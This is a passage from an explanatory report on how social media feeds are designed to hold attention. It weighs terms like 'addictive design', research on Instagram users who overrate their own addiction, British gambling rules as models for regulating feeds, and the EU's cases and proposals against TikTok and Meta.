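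"Doomscrolling" is probably the most successful of the six in ordinary speech, because it describes the experience exactly. But it covers only bad news, so it leaves out the person who watches cat melodramas until two in the morning. It also describes what the user does, and we have no matching verb for what Instagram was doing while Nadia was doomscrolling.

"Addictive feed" is the easiest term to apply in court because the New York law defines it mainly by whether a feed selects posts using data about the user, so a court doesn't have to decide whether anybody is addicted. But this definition can include a harmless personalised feed of gardening tips and miss a feed that shows everyone the same gripping videos. In effect, it is a rule about personalisation, and "addictive" describes legislators' reason for wanting it.

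Although "algorithmic complacency" is useless as a legal term, it describes something the other five terms miss. Some people are content with their feeds and have never considered an alternative. One such viewer discovered YouTube's subscriptions page through a discussion of Watson's video. The viewer's behaviour wasn't compulsive, and learning that the page existed may have been all the help they needed.

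One name need not serve every purpose. Newspapers write about joyriding, while English prosecutors charge people with taking a vehicle without authority. A vivid word can help people recognise and discuss an experience, and a duller one can define what a court should look for. A word that is vivid because of its medical associations causes problems when it also has to serve as a legal test.

### What the word "addiction" does to users

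The best evidence on the harm a poorly chosen name can do comes from two studies of Instagram users by the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, published in November 2025. The first surveyed 380 adults who were roughly representative of the app's American users. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that 18 per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, including 5 per cent who agreed substantially. Only 2 per cent had symptoms, such as cravings and withdrawal, that suggested a risk of addiction. So at most about one in nine of those who thought they were addicted had such symptoms.

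Frequency of Instagram use alone did not determine who was at risk of addiction, though people who used it more tended to have stronger habits. Ahene writes in *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds* that participants averaged 10.47 hours a week on the app, and one reported 74. Anderson and Wood conclude that most people who think they are addicted have a habit rather than an addiction.

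They suspected that the news media had encouraged the mistake. Between November 2021 and November 2024, they found 4,383 articles in American news outlets that mentioned "social media addiction" and only 50 that mentioned "social media habit", a ratio of about 88 to 1. This ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because a journalist who denied that social media addiction exists would still use the phrase, and one describing a habit might well write "scrolling too much". The count also can't show that the people who called themselves addicted had read any of these articles.

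In the second study, Anderson and Wood tested how the label affects people by dividing 824 adult Instagram users into two groups. One group reflected on their addiction to Instagram, then answered questions about how much control they felt they had and who was to blame for their overuse. The other group answered the same questions without reflecting first. People who had reflected on their use as an addiction felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the platform more. This is evidence against the hope that the word "addiction" will shift the blame from users to companies.

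If people feel less able to control a habit, they may stop trying, and the name would then make the harm worse. The label can also lead them to the wrong remedy. The psychologist Natalia Martín-María said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) that treatments for addiction may not work for most of these users. A habit responds better to changing its triggers, such as by turning off notifications, putting the phone out of sight or switching the screen to grey. This is an example of Falbo's worry that a dramatic concept can crowd out a more accurate and useful one.

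However, the experiment is less conclusive than it sounds. The comparison group did not reflect on their use, so some of the effect may come from thinking about overuse rather than from the label. A third group that reflected on Instagram as a habit would have helped to separate these effects. The questions also measured how people felt straight afterwards, not whether they went on to use Instagram more. And some participants may have felt less in control because reflecting made them notice that they had less control than they had thought.

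The survey figures also need careful interpretation. The 2 per cent is about eight people out of 380, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1 to 4 per cent. Even 2 per cent of 121.4 million American users would be some 2.4 million people. Participants averaged 44 years old, and Martín-María recommends repeating the research with people aged 12 to 30. Those who called themselves addicted may not have been wrong, either. People often use the word to mean "I use this more than I'd like to", and the experiment on phone use by Allcott and colleagues suggests that this is true of many people who would not meet a clinical standard for addiction.

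Esther Rincón, who studies psychology and technology at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that patients rarely come in because they think they are addicted to Instagram. They usually have another problem, such as anxiety or depression, and the overuse emerges later. But she also sees very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Even if a name for the harm makes the typical user too pessimistic, it might prompt one of these families to get help sooner.

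Some commentators, such as Techdirt in *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media*, have drawn a much stronger conclusion from this research. Anderson and Wood did not measure how much harm social media does, so their results can't show whether the narrative does more harm. The results support Anderson and Wood's more modest recommendation that journalists and policymakers use the word "addiction" more selectively.

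### Is "addictive design" a made-up category?

European legislators are moving in the other direction. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that "addictive design" recently appeared for the first time in the operative provisions of EU legislative texts, namely the Digital Fairness Act and a separate proposal called the KIDS Act. The day after the Commission published the Digital Fairness Act, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked the term. Its head of European tech policy, Patrick Grady, called addictive design a "made-up category" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that the Commission had cited no clinical evidence that the features in question cause addiction because none exists. He added that if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "compulsive"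 or "excessive" use, then books and television might be addictive too.

Grady is right about the diagnosis, but a category of designs need not correspond to a disease. Road-safety officials can call a dashboard screen distracting without diagnosing drivers with a disorder. They need evidence that drivers who use the screen take their eyes off the road. Similarly, a regulator who wants to restrict autoplay needs evidence that it keeps people watching for longer than they want to, and should not look for it in clinical trials of addiction. People also had to invent the terms "sexual harassment" and "dark patterns". The test of a category is whether the things in it have enough in common to justify treating them alike.

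The word "addictive" is powerful because it makes people think of nicotine and heroin. A legislator who replies that no diagnosis is necessary can't then rely on those associations to show that the harm is serious. The evidence has to come from the designs' effects on people's time, sleep and plans, and for most adults the effects that researchers have measured are far milder than the word suggests. ITIF's objection to the word "addictive" is therefore stronger than its objection to the category.

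The point about books and television needs a better answer than that everyone can tell the difference. Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between items a person wants and items that merely keep them watching suggests one. A regulator could define use as excessive when it goes beyond what users prefer, and then test features one at a time. Suppose people try an app for a month with autoplay and a month without it, and average 60 minutes an evening with it and 50 without. The company then asks them to choose a setting, with neither preselected because many people keep the default. If 70 per cent choose to have autoplay off, the feature was keeping many of them watching for longer than they wanted. If 90 per cent choose to have it on, it looks more like a convenience.

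Most novels would pass a test like this, because few readers would choose an edition without the cliffhangers. Some television might fail it, and a regulator would then have to explain why the same rule shouldn't apply there. The regulator could also define the test without mentioning addiction, and so could call the features that failed it something plainer, such as "overuse features".

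## Which gambling rules could apply to feeds, and would they work?

Regulators could borrow rules on overuse from gambling, where governments have long restricted products that people find hard to stop using. The Next Web's *Your social media apps are as addictive as slot machines* (2018) suggested limiting how much content an app may serve in a given period, restricting design features such as bright red notification badges, and requiring full disclosure of the possible effects of long use. It argued that legislators were unlikely to act, because harm from an app is harder to prove than a gambler's losses, apps cross borders, and companies can invent new features faster than officials can ban old ones.

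Since then, Britain has introduced detailed rules for online slot machines, so there is now some evidence about what such rules do.

### Why a feed isn't gambling in law

To identify gambling, American courts traditionally look for three elements: consideration (something the player gives up to take part), chance and a prize. According to *Reconsidering The Legal Definition of Gambling*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, courts have often applied this test even where a statute defines gambling, because they feared that operators would get round the statute.

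Britain's Gambling Act 2005 defines gaming as playing a game of chance for a prize of money or something worth money. The definition doesn't require a stake, so a person can be gaming "whether or not he risks losing anything at the game".

Nadia's evening on Instagram has something like the first two American elements. She gave up an hour that Meta could sell to advertisers, and she couldn't predict which videos would be good. But she couldn't win anything she could sell or exchange, so her scrolling doesn't count as gambling under either the American or the British test. British ministers can declare that an activity counts as a game, or as a game of chance, but they can't use that power to change the definition of a prize. People who post come closer to gambling, since TikTok pays creators partly by views and nobody can be sure which video will succeed. But the same reasoning would also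 cover novelists, who can't be sure which book will sell.

Loot boxes are the borderline case. These are packages in video games, often bought with real money, whose contents players discover only when they open them. Payment and chance are obvious, so the dispute is about the prize. *Loot Boxes*, an article in the South Carolina Law Review, explains that they often fall outside the American definition of gambling, which requires the player to win a "thing of value". Cosmetic items, such as a new costume for a character, are the hardest to classify. Curatola (2026), in *Skin in the Game*, argues that even loot boxes containing these items satisfy all three elements, and that selling them also breaks federal law on unfair and deceptive practices. Under the British wording, a costume that players can sell for £50 looks much more like a prize than one they can never transfer.

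A feed is less like gambling than a loot box is, because users don't pay for each item or win anything they can keep. That difference only determines how existing law classifies feeds. A legislature can apply a slot machine rule to feeds without classifying them as gambling, so it matters more whether the rule works for slot machines and whether it would work for feeds for the same reason.

### Britain's rules for online slots

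The Gambling Commission licenses gambling companies in Britain and sets standards for their games. The rules in the table come from the Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards* and *Online slots stake limit guidance*.

| Rule for online slots | Nearest equivalent for a feed |
|---|---|
| At least 2.5 seconds between the start of one game and the start of the next | A minimum delay between items |
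| The player must release and press the button again for every game | No autoplay, or pages that end |
| No lights or sounds to celebrate a return no bigger than the stake | No exciting alerts about trivial events |
| No encouragement to continue after a player has indicated a wish to stop | No notifications to lure back someone who has just reached a limit or deleted the app |
| A maximum stake of £5 per game, or £2 for players aged 18 to 24 | A cap on time |

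Other casino games, apart from poker between players, have a minimum of 5 seconds.

The limits are less strict than they sound. At 2.5 seconds a game, a player can start 1,440 games an hour and stake up to £7,200 at age 25 or £2,880 at age 24. The Bally machines in Las Vegas, designed for 3.5 seconds a game, would comply with the speed rule.

The gambling industry has not shrunk either. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that online casinos' yield, roughly the amount players lose, rose 14.8 per cent to £5.7 billion in 2025/26. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) cites an estimate that between 1 million and 1.5 million adults in Great Britain have a gambling problem. The committee concluded that a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising would do more than any other policy to reduce harm. Since regulation has not ended the harm casinos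 do, similar rules may not be enough to fix feeds.

### Licences and product tests

The other rules are enforced through licensing. When ministers introduced the stake limit, they attached it to every online casino's licence, including those the Commission had already issued. A company that ignores a licence condition can lose the right to trade.

Product testing suits slot machines because their software stays the same until someone changes it. A laboratory can check that the random number generator works and that the game pays back the advertised share of stakes. A feed differs for each user and changes as the model retrains. If Mick's account is right, X changed the weight on "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, so a certificate issued in August would have been out of date by Christmas.

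A regulator could test a feed's effects instead of its code. Platforms already run experiments before they adopt a change, and the law could require them to submit the results, including how much the change affected time spent and whether users kept it when they had a free choice. This duty could apply automatically to platforms above a certain size, without a licence. Licensing platforms would be riskier than licensing casinos, because a government that could withdraw Facebook's licence would have power over what people read about the government.

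### Replacing the ranking

A simpler approach is to require platforms to offer a chronological feed, which doesn't rank posts by predicted engagement. In the largest test of this, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen, consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports that time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. It also reports that a group of Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day.

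As in the Douyin experiment, a fall in use may only mean that the feed has become duller. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, users only slightly preferred ranked tweets, which suggests that they would lose little enjoyment by switching to a chronological feed. But in the 2020 experiment, chronological feeds showed users more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Users' political attitudes did not change measurably.

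In an experiment published in *Nature*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. When people who had been using the chronological feed moved to the algorithmic one, they engaged more and their opinions on several political issues became more conservative. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect on their opinions. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. A chronological feed therefore still shows posts from accounts that people followed because of the algorithm, so a rule requiring one might do more for new users than for established ones. It would also do little for TikTok users who follow nobody.

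Users could instead decide what their feed contains. Many want this more than they want to watch less. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that 48 per cent were trying to take more control of their time on the site or planned to within a month. Of the goals people described, 37 per cent were about spending less time, while 51 per cent were about seeing more of some kinds of content or less of others. A time limit doesn't help someone who wants to swap comedy clips for programming lessons.

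Lukoff and colleagues then built an app for watching YouTube in two modes. Explore mode opened on recommendations and played the next video automatically. Focus mode opened on a search box and had no autoplay or related videos. Forty-six people who wanted to change their habits spent a week with each mode and a week with a version that let them switch between the two. Being able to switch gave them a greater sense of control, left them more satisfied and fitted their goals better. The study probably overstates the benefits of the switchable version, though, because the researchers couldn't use YouTube's personalised recommendations and added the word "viral" to every search in Explore mode to make the results more distracting. Real YouTube may be both more useful and harder to resist than the version they tested.

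El Malki and colleagues built Bonsai, which creates a feed on the social network Bluesky from a written description. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules, scores posts against them, and ranks the results according to how much the user values relevance, recency and popularity. In a study lasting several weeks, 15 users discovered new material and filtered out posts they disliked, but some found the work tiring.

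Part of the difficulty is that people don't know how to describe what they want. A person who asks for "funny posts" may not have thought about how much sarcasm they can stand. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed, then randomly assigned some to an interview with a language model about details and awkward cases, while the others revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed to their first attempt and 29 per cent preferred the first. Those who worked alone were almost evenly split. The interview helped, but the study compared the resulting feed with one people had described themselves, not with one that a company had tuned to hold their attention.

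Offering a choice may change little if few users take it up. El Malki and colleagues observe that many customisation tools remain niche while engagement-ranked feeds remain the default. To reach complacent users too, a law could require platforms to ask every user to pick a feed when they open an account, with no option preselected.

### Slower games and no autoplay

Britain's speed limit for slots began in October 2021, together with a ban on automatic play. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compares data from a sample of companies for the six months before and after the changes.

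| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Slot sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Accounts losing over £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Stakes above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |

If the figures for sessions and spins cover the same companies, the average session fell from about 182 spins to 155. But people started 20 per cent more sessions, so total spins rose slightly. The number of sessions over an hour also rose by about 6 per cent, even though they made up a smaller share of all sessions. Some players may have divided the same amount of play into shorter visits.

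The comparison had no control group. The earlier period covered spring and summer, while the later one covered autumn and winter, when people spend more evenings indoors. Slots were also already growing in popularity. The Gambling Commission found no sizeable shift to other gambling products. According to Focus Gaming News' *UK Gambling Commission says slot reforms helped reduce play intensity*, the Commission also found no evidence that players enjoyed slots less. This is encouraging for efforts to slow down feeds without spoiling them, though the changes in play were small.

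The speed limit on slot machines doesn't transfer well to feeds. A slot player's average loss per hour is the number of games multiplied by the stake and the house edge. With a £1 stake and an edge of 5 per cent, slowing play from 1,440 games an hour to 720 cuts the loss from £72 to £36. Feed users lose time instead of money, so showing them fewer videos an hour doesn't reduce their hourly loss. A delay between videos would help only if it led people to stop sooner, and it might make them sit through bad videos to avoid the delay.

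A delay before the app opens makes more sense, because it comes when the person can still spend the whole evening on something else. El Malki and colleagues describe OneSec, a tool that inserts a pause and a breathing prompt when someone opens an app they have chosen to restrict, and count it among the tools that reduce unwanted use.

The ban on automatic play transfers better to feeds. Michel and Gandon point out in *Pay Attention* that video autoplay also removes the decision to continue. Turning autoplay off reduced viewing in the randomised experiment that Dong and colleagues cite, but some participants wanted it back. So a rule that turned autoplay off by default but let users turn it on would probably suit more people than a ban.

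TikTok and Instagram users, however, already swipe every few seconds to reach the next short video. This technically satisfies the British rule, but it doesn't seem to slow them down. For these feeds, the closest equivalent would be a page that ends, and the Twitter study that Dong and colleagues describe suggests that users would welcome one.

### Why time is hard to limit

When the British government decided to limit stakes on online slots, ministers could draw a comparison with land-based gambling machines, which already had stake limits. The £5 online limit took effect on 9 April 2025, and the £2 limit for younger adults on 21 May. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, just before the limits took effect.

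The yield from slots rose 12 per cent to £773 million, while active accounts rose 6 per cent and spins 7 per cent. The average session fell from 136 spins to 124, and the average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82. That means the average loss per spin rose, from 2.9p to 3.1p. A stake limit can leave the average spin unchanged because so few spins exceed it, and it protects people mainly from the rare bets large enough to ruin them. In the six months after the 2021 rules took effect, only 3.3 per cent of stakes were above £2, but 174,943 were above £100.

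Sessions longer than an hour fell from 5.9 to 4.4 per cent of the total, but some companies had changed how they measure session length. The Commission expects early findings from an independent evaluation of the limits by the end of 2026.

No single swipe on a feed does serious harm. People lose an evening a few seconds at a time, so a limit on the length of each item would ban documentaries and allow an endless run of short clips. Because only the total matters, the equivalent of a stake limit would be a daily time allowance. That would be far more restrictive than the slot rule, which lets an adult stake thousands of pounds an hour. There is also no obvious figure to choose, since forty minutes might be too much for someone with an exam the next day and too little for someone recovering from an operation.

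Limits that people set for themselves avoid this problem, and they reduced phone use in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. El Malki and colleagues mention MyTime, a scheduling tool that reduced by 21 per cent the time people spent on apps they considered a poor use of time, without affecting their use of apps they found useful.

These tools have to be strict enough to work and mild enough for people to keep using them. Lukoff and colleagues give Apple's Screen Time, which lets users tap "Ignore Limit", as an example of weak enforcement, and the blocking program Freedom, which has no override, as one of strong enforcement. Users often get round the weak kind and abandon the strong kind in frustration. Users of another tool, HabitLab, tended to start with difficult settings and drift towards easier ones, while still hoping to return to the difficult ones.

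Most British banks let customers block payments to gambling companies, and many make them wait, usually 48 or 72 hours, before the block is lifted, according to Gamstop (2026), which runs Britain's self-exclusion scheme. A similar delay would make Nadia's 30-minute limit harder to dismiss at half past ten. Platforms could offer this now, and a regulator could require it without deciding how long anyone should scroll.

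Break prompts are gentler still. Most major platforms offer them, but *Learning to Suggest Breaks* notes that users must set them up. The paper presents software that chooses the timing instead, and this software performed well in simulations based on real ratings data. But it chooses breaks that maximise long-term engagement, so a company could present it as a well-being feature while using the breaks to make people want more of the feed.

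### Self-exclusion

People who register with Gamstop lose access to licensed online gambling sites for a period they choose, from six months to five years. In July 2026, 614,738 people were on the register, and more than half had chosen five years. Registrations in the first half of the year were 16 per cent higher than a year earlier, and 26 per cent higher among people under 25.

GAMSTOP's results look good, though they come from a survey of users without a comparison group. SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025) reports that in an evaluation by the research company Ipsos, 75 per cent of users had stopped gambling online and almost half had stopped gambling altogether. People probably sign up when their gambling is at its worst, so some would have cut down anyway, and those who relapsed may have been less willing to answer. Users can also get round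 the scheme by betting with unlicensed companies. About 8 per cent have done so, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025), and some of these companies' sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos".

Anyone can already delete an app, but in the deactivation experiment, people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps. A shared register would block TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram's recommendations together. It would work best if it blocked only the feeds and left messages, searches and group pages available. Otherwise, students who want to escape the feeds would still have to give up hearing about their friends' plans.

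Enforcement would be harder than in gambling. A gambling company has to know who its customers are, whereas someone can open a new social media account in a minute with another email address. A register that people could not evade would require identity checks for everyone, including those with good reasons to stay anonymous. A voluntary version that worked on a person's own devices would be easier to evade but much less intrusive.

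The rule against encouraging players who want to stop would be simpler to adopt. The Commission's guidance gives the example of a free game offered to a customer who has chosen to leave. The equivalent for Instagram would be a notification sent to Nadia just after she reached her limit or deleted the app. A ban on such messages would not harm contented users, and the company already has the information it needs to comply.

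### Warnings, levies and customers in trouble

Warnings are popular with legislators, including in some American states, because they leave people free to ignore them, which is also their weakness. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Research Says Available Information Is Not Informed Choice*, reports that the regulator asked gamblers about informed choice and found a gap between having information available and feeling informed.

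A label on a feed could fail in the same way, or worse. Anderson and Wood's experiment on Instagram users gives regulators a reason to avoid the word "addiction", although it did not test a label. Information about a person's own behaviour might be more useful. Online slots must show players how much they have lost and how long they have played during a session, and a feed could show someone that they have been watching for 52 minutes. Any interruption gives people a chance to stop, so researchers would need to compare the message with a blank screen shown for the same length of time to find out whether the message itself matters.

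Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, reports that new machines in British venues will have time and loss limits from that date and show the player's net position on the screen. Existing machines are exempt, so players may go on using them for years. Feeds would not face this delay, because a company can update every copy of its app within days.

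Britain has also charged gambling companies a compulsory levy since April 2025. Clifford Chance's *UK Gambling Regulations* (2025) lists the levy's purposes as research, prevention and treatment. A levy on large platforms could pay for some of the missing experiments on feeds without leaving researchers dependent on the companies they study. It would do little to change the feeds, because a platform that pays 1 per cent of its revenue still earns the most from the same design. A charge on each hour of viewing after midnight would alter the incentive, but it would also apply to harmless viewing, such as a nurse relaxing after a late shift.

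Gambling companies must also look out for customers who show signs of harm. In the first three months of 2026, large online operators contacted customers 5.2 million times for this reason, 32 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of these contacts were automated, and direct contacts fell by 9 per cent. The Gambling Commission attributes the rise in automated messages partly to changes in the companies' algorithms, so the total is a poor measure of how many people got help. *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the regulator will also phase in financial checks on high-spending online gamblers.

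A platform could look for similar signs, such as repeated late-night sessions or limits that someone sets and then dismisses, but it would make many mistakes. Suppose 3 per cent of users have a serious problem, and the software detects 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it would correctly flag 24 and wrongly flag 97, so only about one in five of those flagged would need help. That error rate is tolerable if the platform offers them a firmer limit, but not if it locks their accounts. The law would also have to stop companies from using the same predictions to time notifications.

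### Age limits or design rules?

A much simpler option is to keep children off the platforms. The technology journalist Casey Newton argues for this in an article discussed in Pixel Envy's *A Slot Machine for Feelings in Every Pocket*. He accepts that a ban for under-16s wouldn't instantly improve the average teenager's mental health, but argues that it offers one simple answer to several problems, including predators who contact children, notifications that disrupt lessons and sleep, and recommendations that introduce girls to disordered eating. Society keeps 13-year-olds out of casinos for similar reasons, and doesn't require casinos to redesign their machines first.

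An age limit has advantages besides simplicity. It doesn't require officials to define excessive use or keep up with each new feature, and it avoids most of the liberal objections, which concern adults. It may also free children from the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students, because it would apply to a child's classmates too, and parents acting individually can't keep those classmates off TikTok.

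Pixel Envy replies that of the harms on Newton's list, only contact with predators is specific to children. Adults in their thirties and forties also complain that apps take up their time and give them too little control over what they see. If these apps work like slot machines for users of all ages, age checks leave that design unchanged. An age limit also protects teenagers only until they reach it, after which they get the full product with no practice in using it.

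To exclude children reliably, a platform must check adults' ages too, and some children will still get round the checks. Design rules, such as those the European Commission has proposed, do not require age checks, but regulators have to write them carefully and revise them as products change.

Britain's slot rules show how to combine age checks with limits on the product. According to the *Government response to consultation* from DCMS, the ministry responsible for gambling, companies that could not reliably tell which customers were under 25 could not offer anyone a stake above £2. A law on feeds could work the same way. Platforms would give everyone a version with no autoplay, no late-night notifications and pages that end, and adults who wanted the other version could prove their age and switch. People who preferred not to show identification would keep their accounts and use the default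 version.

Newton's argument is most persuasive as a case for setting an age limit first, because that can protect children while researchers test design rules. But legislators may feel less urgency about design rules once an age limit is in place. Britain's Gambling Act of 2005 barred children from online casinos, but the country did not limit the speed of online slots until 2021 or their stakes until 2025.

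## What rules on addictive design exist or are proposed outside the United States?

The European Union is pursuing both age limits and design rules. An existing law makes large platforms responsible for the risks they create, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, is using it against TikTok and Meta. In the autumn of 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which covers children, and the Digital Fairness Act, which covers all consumers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before either becomes law, and they may change the proposals a great deal.

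### The duty to look for risks

The EU's existing law is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the serious risks that their design and algorithms pose, for example to minors, public health or users' mental well-being, and Article 35 requires them to take effective measures to reduce those risks. The DSA does not use the term "addictive design", as the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) notes, but the Commission treats it as one of the risks that platforms must assess and reduce.

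Britain sets a fixed speed limit for online slots, but the DSA lets each platform choose its own measures, and the Commission decides afterwards whether they were good enough. Such a law can cover features invented after it was written, but a company can't be sure in advance what will satisfy the regulator. A platform can also break the law without anyone proving that it harmed a user, because failing to examine a serious risk is itself a breach.

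The DSA also requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Europeans can turn off TikTok's personalised recommendations, though they have to find the setting themselves.

### The case against TikTok

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design breaks these rules. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

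According to the Commission, TikTok did not properly assess how these features could harm its users and disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thinks TikTok's safeguards don't work, because users can easily dismiss its screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up its parental controls. It based these conclusions on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, scientific research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

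The announcement is less convincing on why people keep scrolling. It says that TikTok constantly "rewards" users with new content and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode", but there is still no direct evidence that variable rewards keep people scrolling. The complaint about TikTok's safeguards depends instead on whether people who use the screen-time tools cut down, and TikTok has the data to show whether they do.

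The Commission thinks TikTok needs to change its basic design. It suggests introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, adapting the recommender system, and disabling features such as infinite scroll "over time". That phrase could mean that TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, or that the feed should stop after someone has scrolled for a while. A feed that pauses after 40 minutes would be much closer to the present app than one divided into pages of twenty videos.

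If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

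TikTok has dropped a feature under EU pressure before. In 2024 it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, a version of the app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission opened a case within weeks, and TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. The new rewards scheme cost the company far less to give up than the endless feed would.

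### Other cases under the Digital Services Act

On 6 November the Commission issued a preliminary finding about what TikTok's feed shows people, as well as how long it keeps them watching. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, and that the Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators concluded that it had not properly analysed them or put suitable safeguards in place.

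Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that they were addressing a business model. The Commission's finding covers how TikTok ranks videos, which a ban on autoplay would not change. But TikTok might be able to satisfy the Commission by limiting how many videos about sadness it shows in a row, while continuing to rank everything else by engagement.

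Meta faces a case much like the one from February. On 10 July 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*). The findings concern autoplay and infinite scroll, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, puts the largest possible fine at $12 billion. The Commission began investigating Meta in 2024, partly because it suspected that the design of the two apps might encourage behavioural addictions in minors. It is also examining the shopping platform Shein.

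The Commission had not made a final decision on addictive design against either company by early December 2026. AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026), a summary of the November announcement, lists the February findings and July findings on how TikTok protects minors as part of open proceedings. The delay is not unusual. In a case about other parts of the DSA, the Commission took 17 months after its preliminary findings to fine X €120 million. Companies can also appeal to the EU's courts, so it may be years before anyone knows whether the DSA can force a platform to give up infinite scroll.

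### The KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Stephan Dreyer, a media-law researcher in Hamburg, writes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* ("The planned EU KIDS Act") that the draft's scope includes social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores and AI chatbots, and that it regulates how these services work rather than what people post on them. The age limits come in stages, so some news reports described the proposal as a ban for under-13s and others as a ban for under-15s.

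| Age | What the draft would allow on social networks and video platforms |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account on social networks. From age 3, limited access to video platforms made for young children, through a parent's account, for up to an hour a day and with recommendations and search turned off |
| 13 and 14 | An account that a parent sets up and supervises, with up to an hour a day on each service |
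| 15 to 17 | An account of their own, on a service that follows the Act's design rules for minors |

Parents of 13- and 14-year-olds could shorten the hour but not extend it. Because the limit applies to each service separately, a 13-year-old with accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube could still spend three hours a day on feeds. The draft sets no age limit for watching videos without an account, which YouTube allows. It also leaves out messaging services, so classmates could still make plans on WhatsApp. That would ease the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students.

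The age limits apply only to services that pose a risk to children, and the draft lists features that create such a risk. A service qualifies if it does any one of the following:

- lets users livestream to an unlimited audience
- lets strangers contact each other
- recommends content on the basis of profiling
- recommends content or contacts beyond a user's own subscriptions
- has a design that encourages heavy use ("Anreize zur Vielnutzung", in Dreyer's summary)

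Dreyer notes that every platform with a large audience already has at least one of these features, so in practice the age limits would apply to all of them. The draft has no exemption for small or new companies, and the Commission could add features to the list without a new law.

Platforms would have six months from the date the rules apply to identify account holders under 15. They would then have to deactivate every account whose owner's age they could not establish. Many adults would not need an age check, because platforms could rely on other strong evidence, such as a credit card on file or an account opened too long ago for its owner to be under 15. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, reports that fines could reach 6 per cent, as under the DSA.

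Some of this overlaps with existing law. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, points out that Article 28 of the DSA already requires platforms open to minors to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security". This wording is so general that the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines in July 2025 to explain it. The guidelines are not binding, but the KIDS Act would impose direct obligations covering recommender systems, notifications, default settings and reward mechanisms.

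It may face objections like those that stopped a French law. France's parliament voted in July 2026 to keep under-15s off social media, but the Constitutional Council blocked the law over its effects on free expression and privacy and its method of checking ages.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. The test under that law is whether a company has distorted a "transactional decision", which most people would take to mean a decision to buy something. Sibony and colleagues point out that the new text expressly includes the decision to continue using a service, so Nadia's hour on Instagram would clearly count, even though she didn't pay or sign anything.

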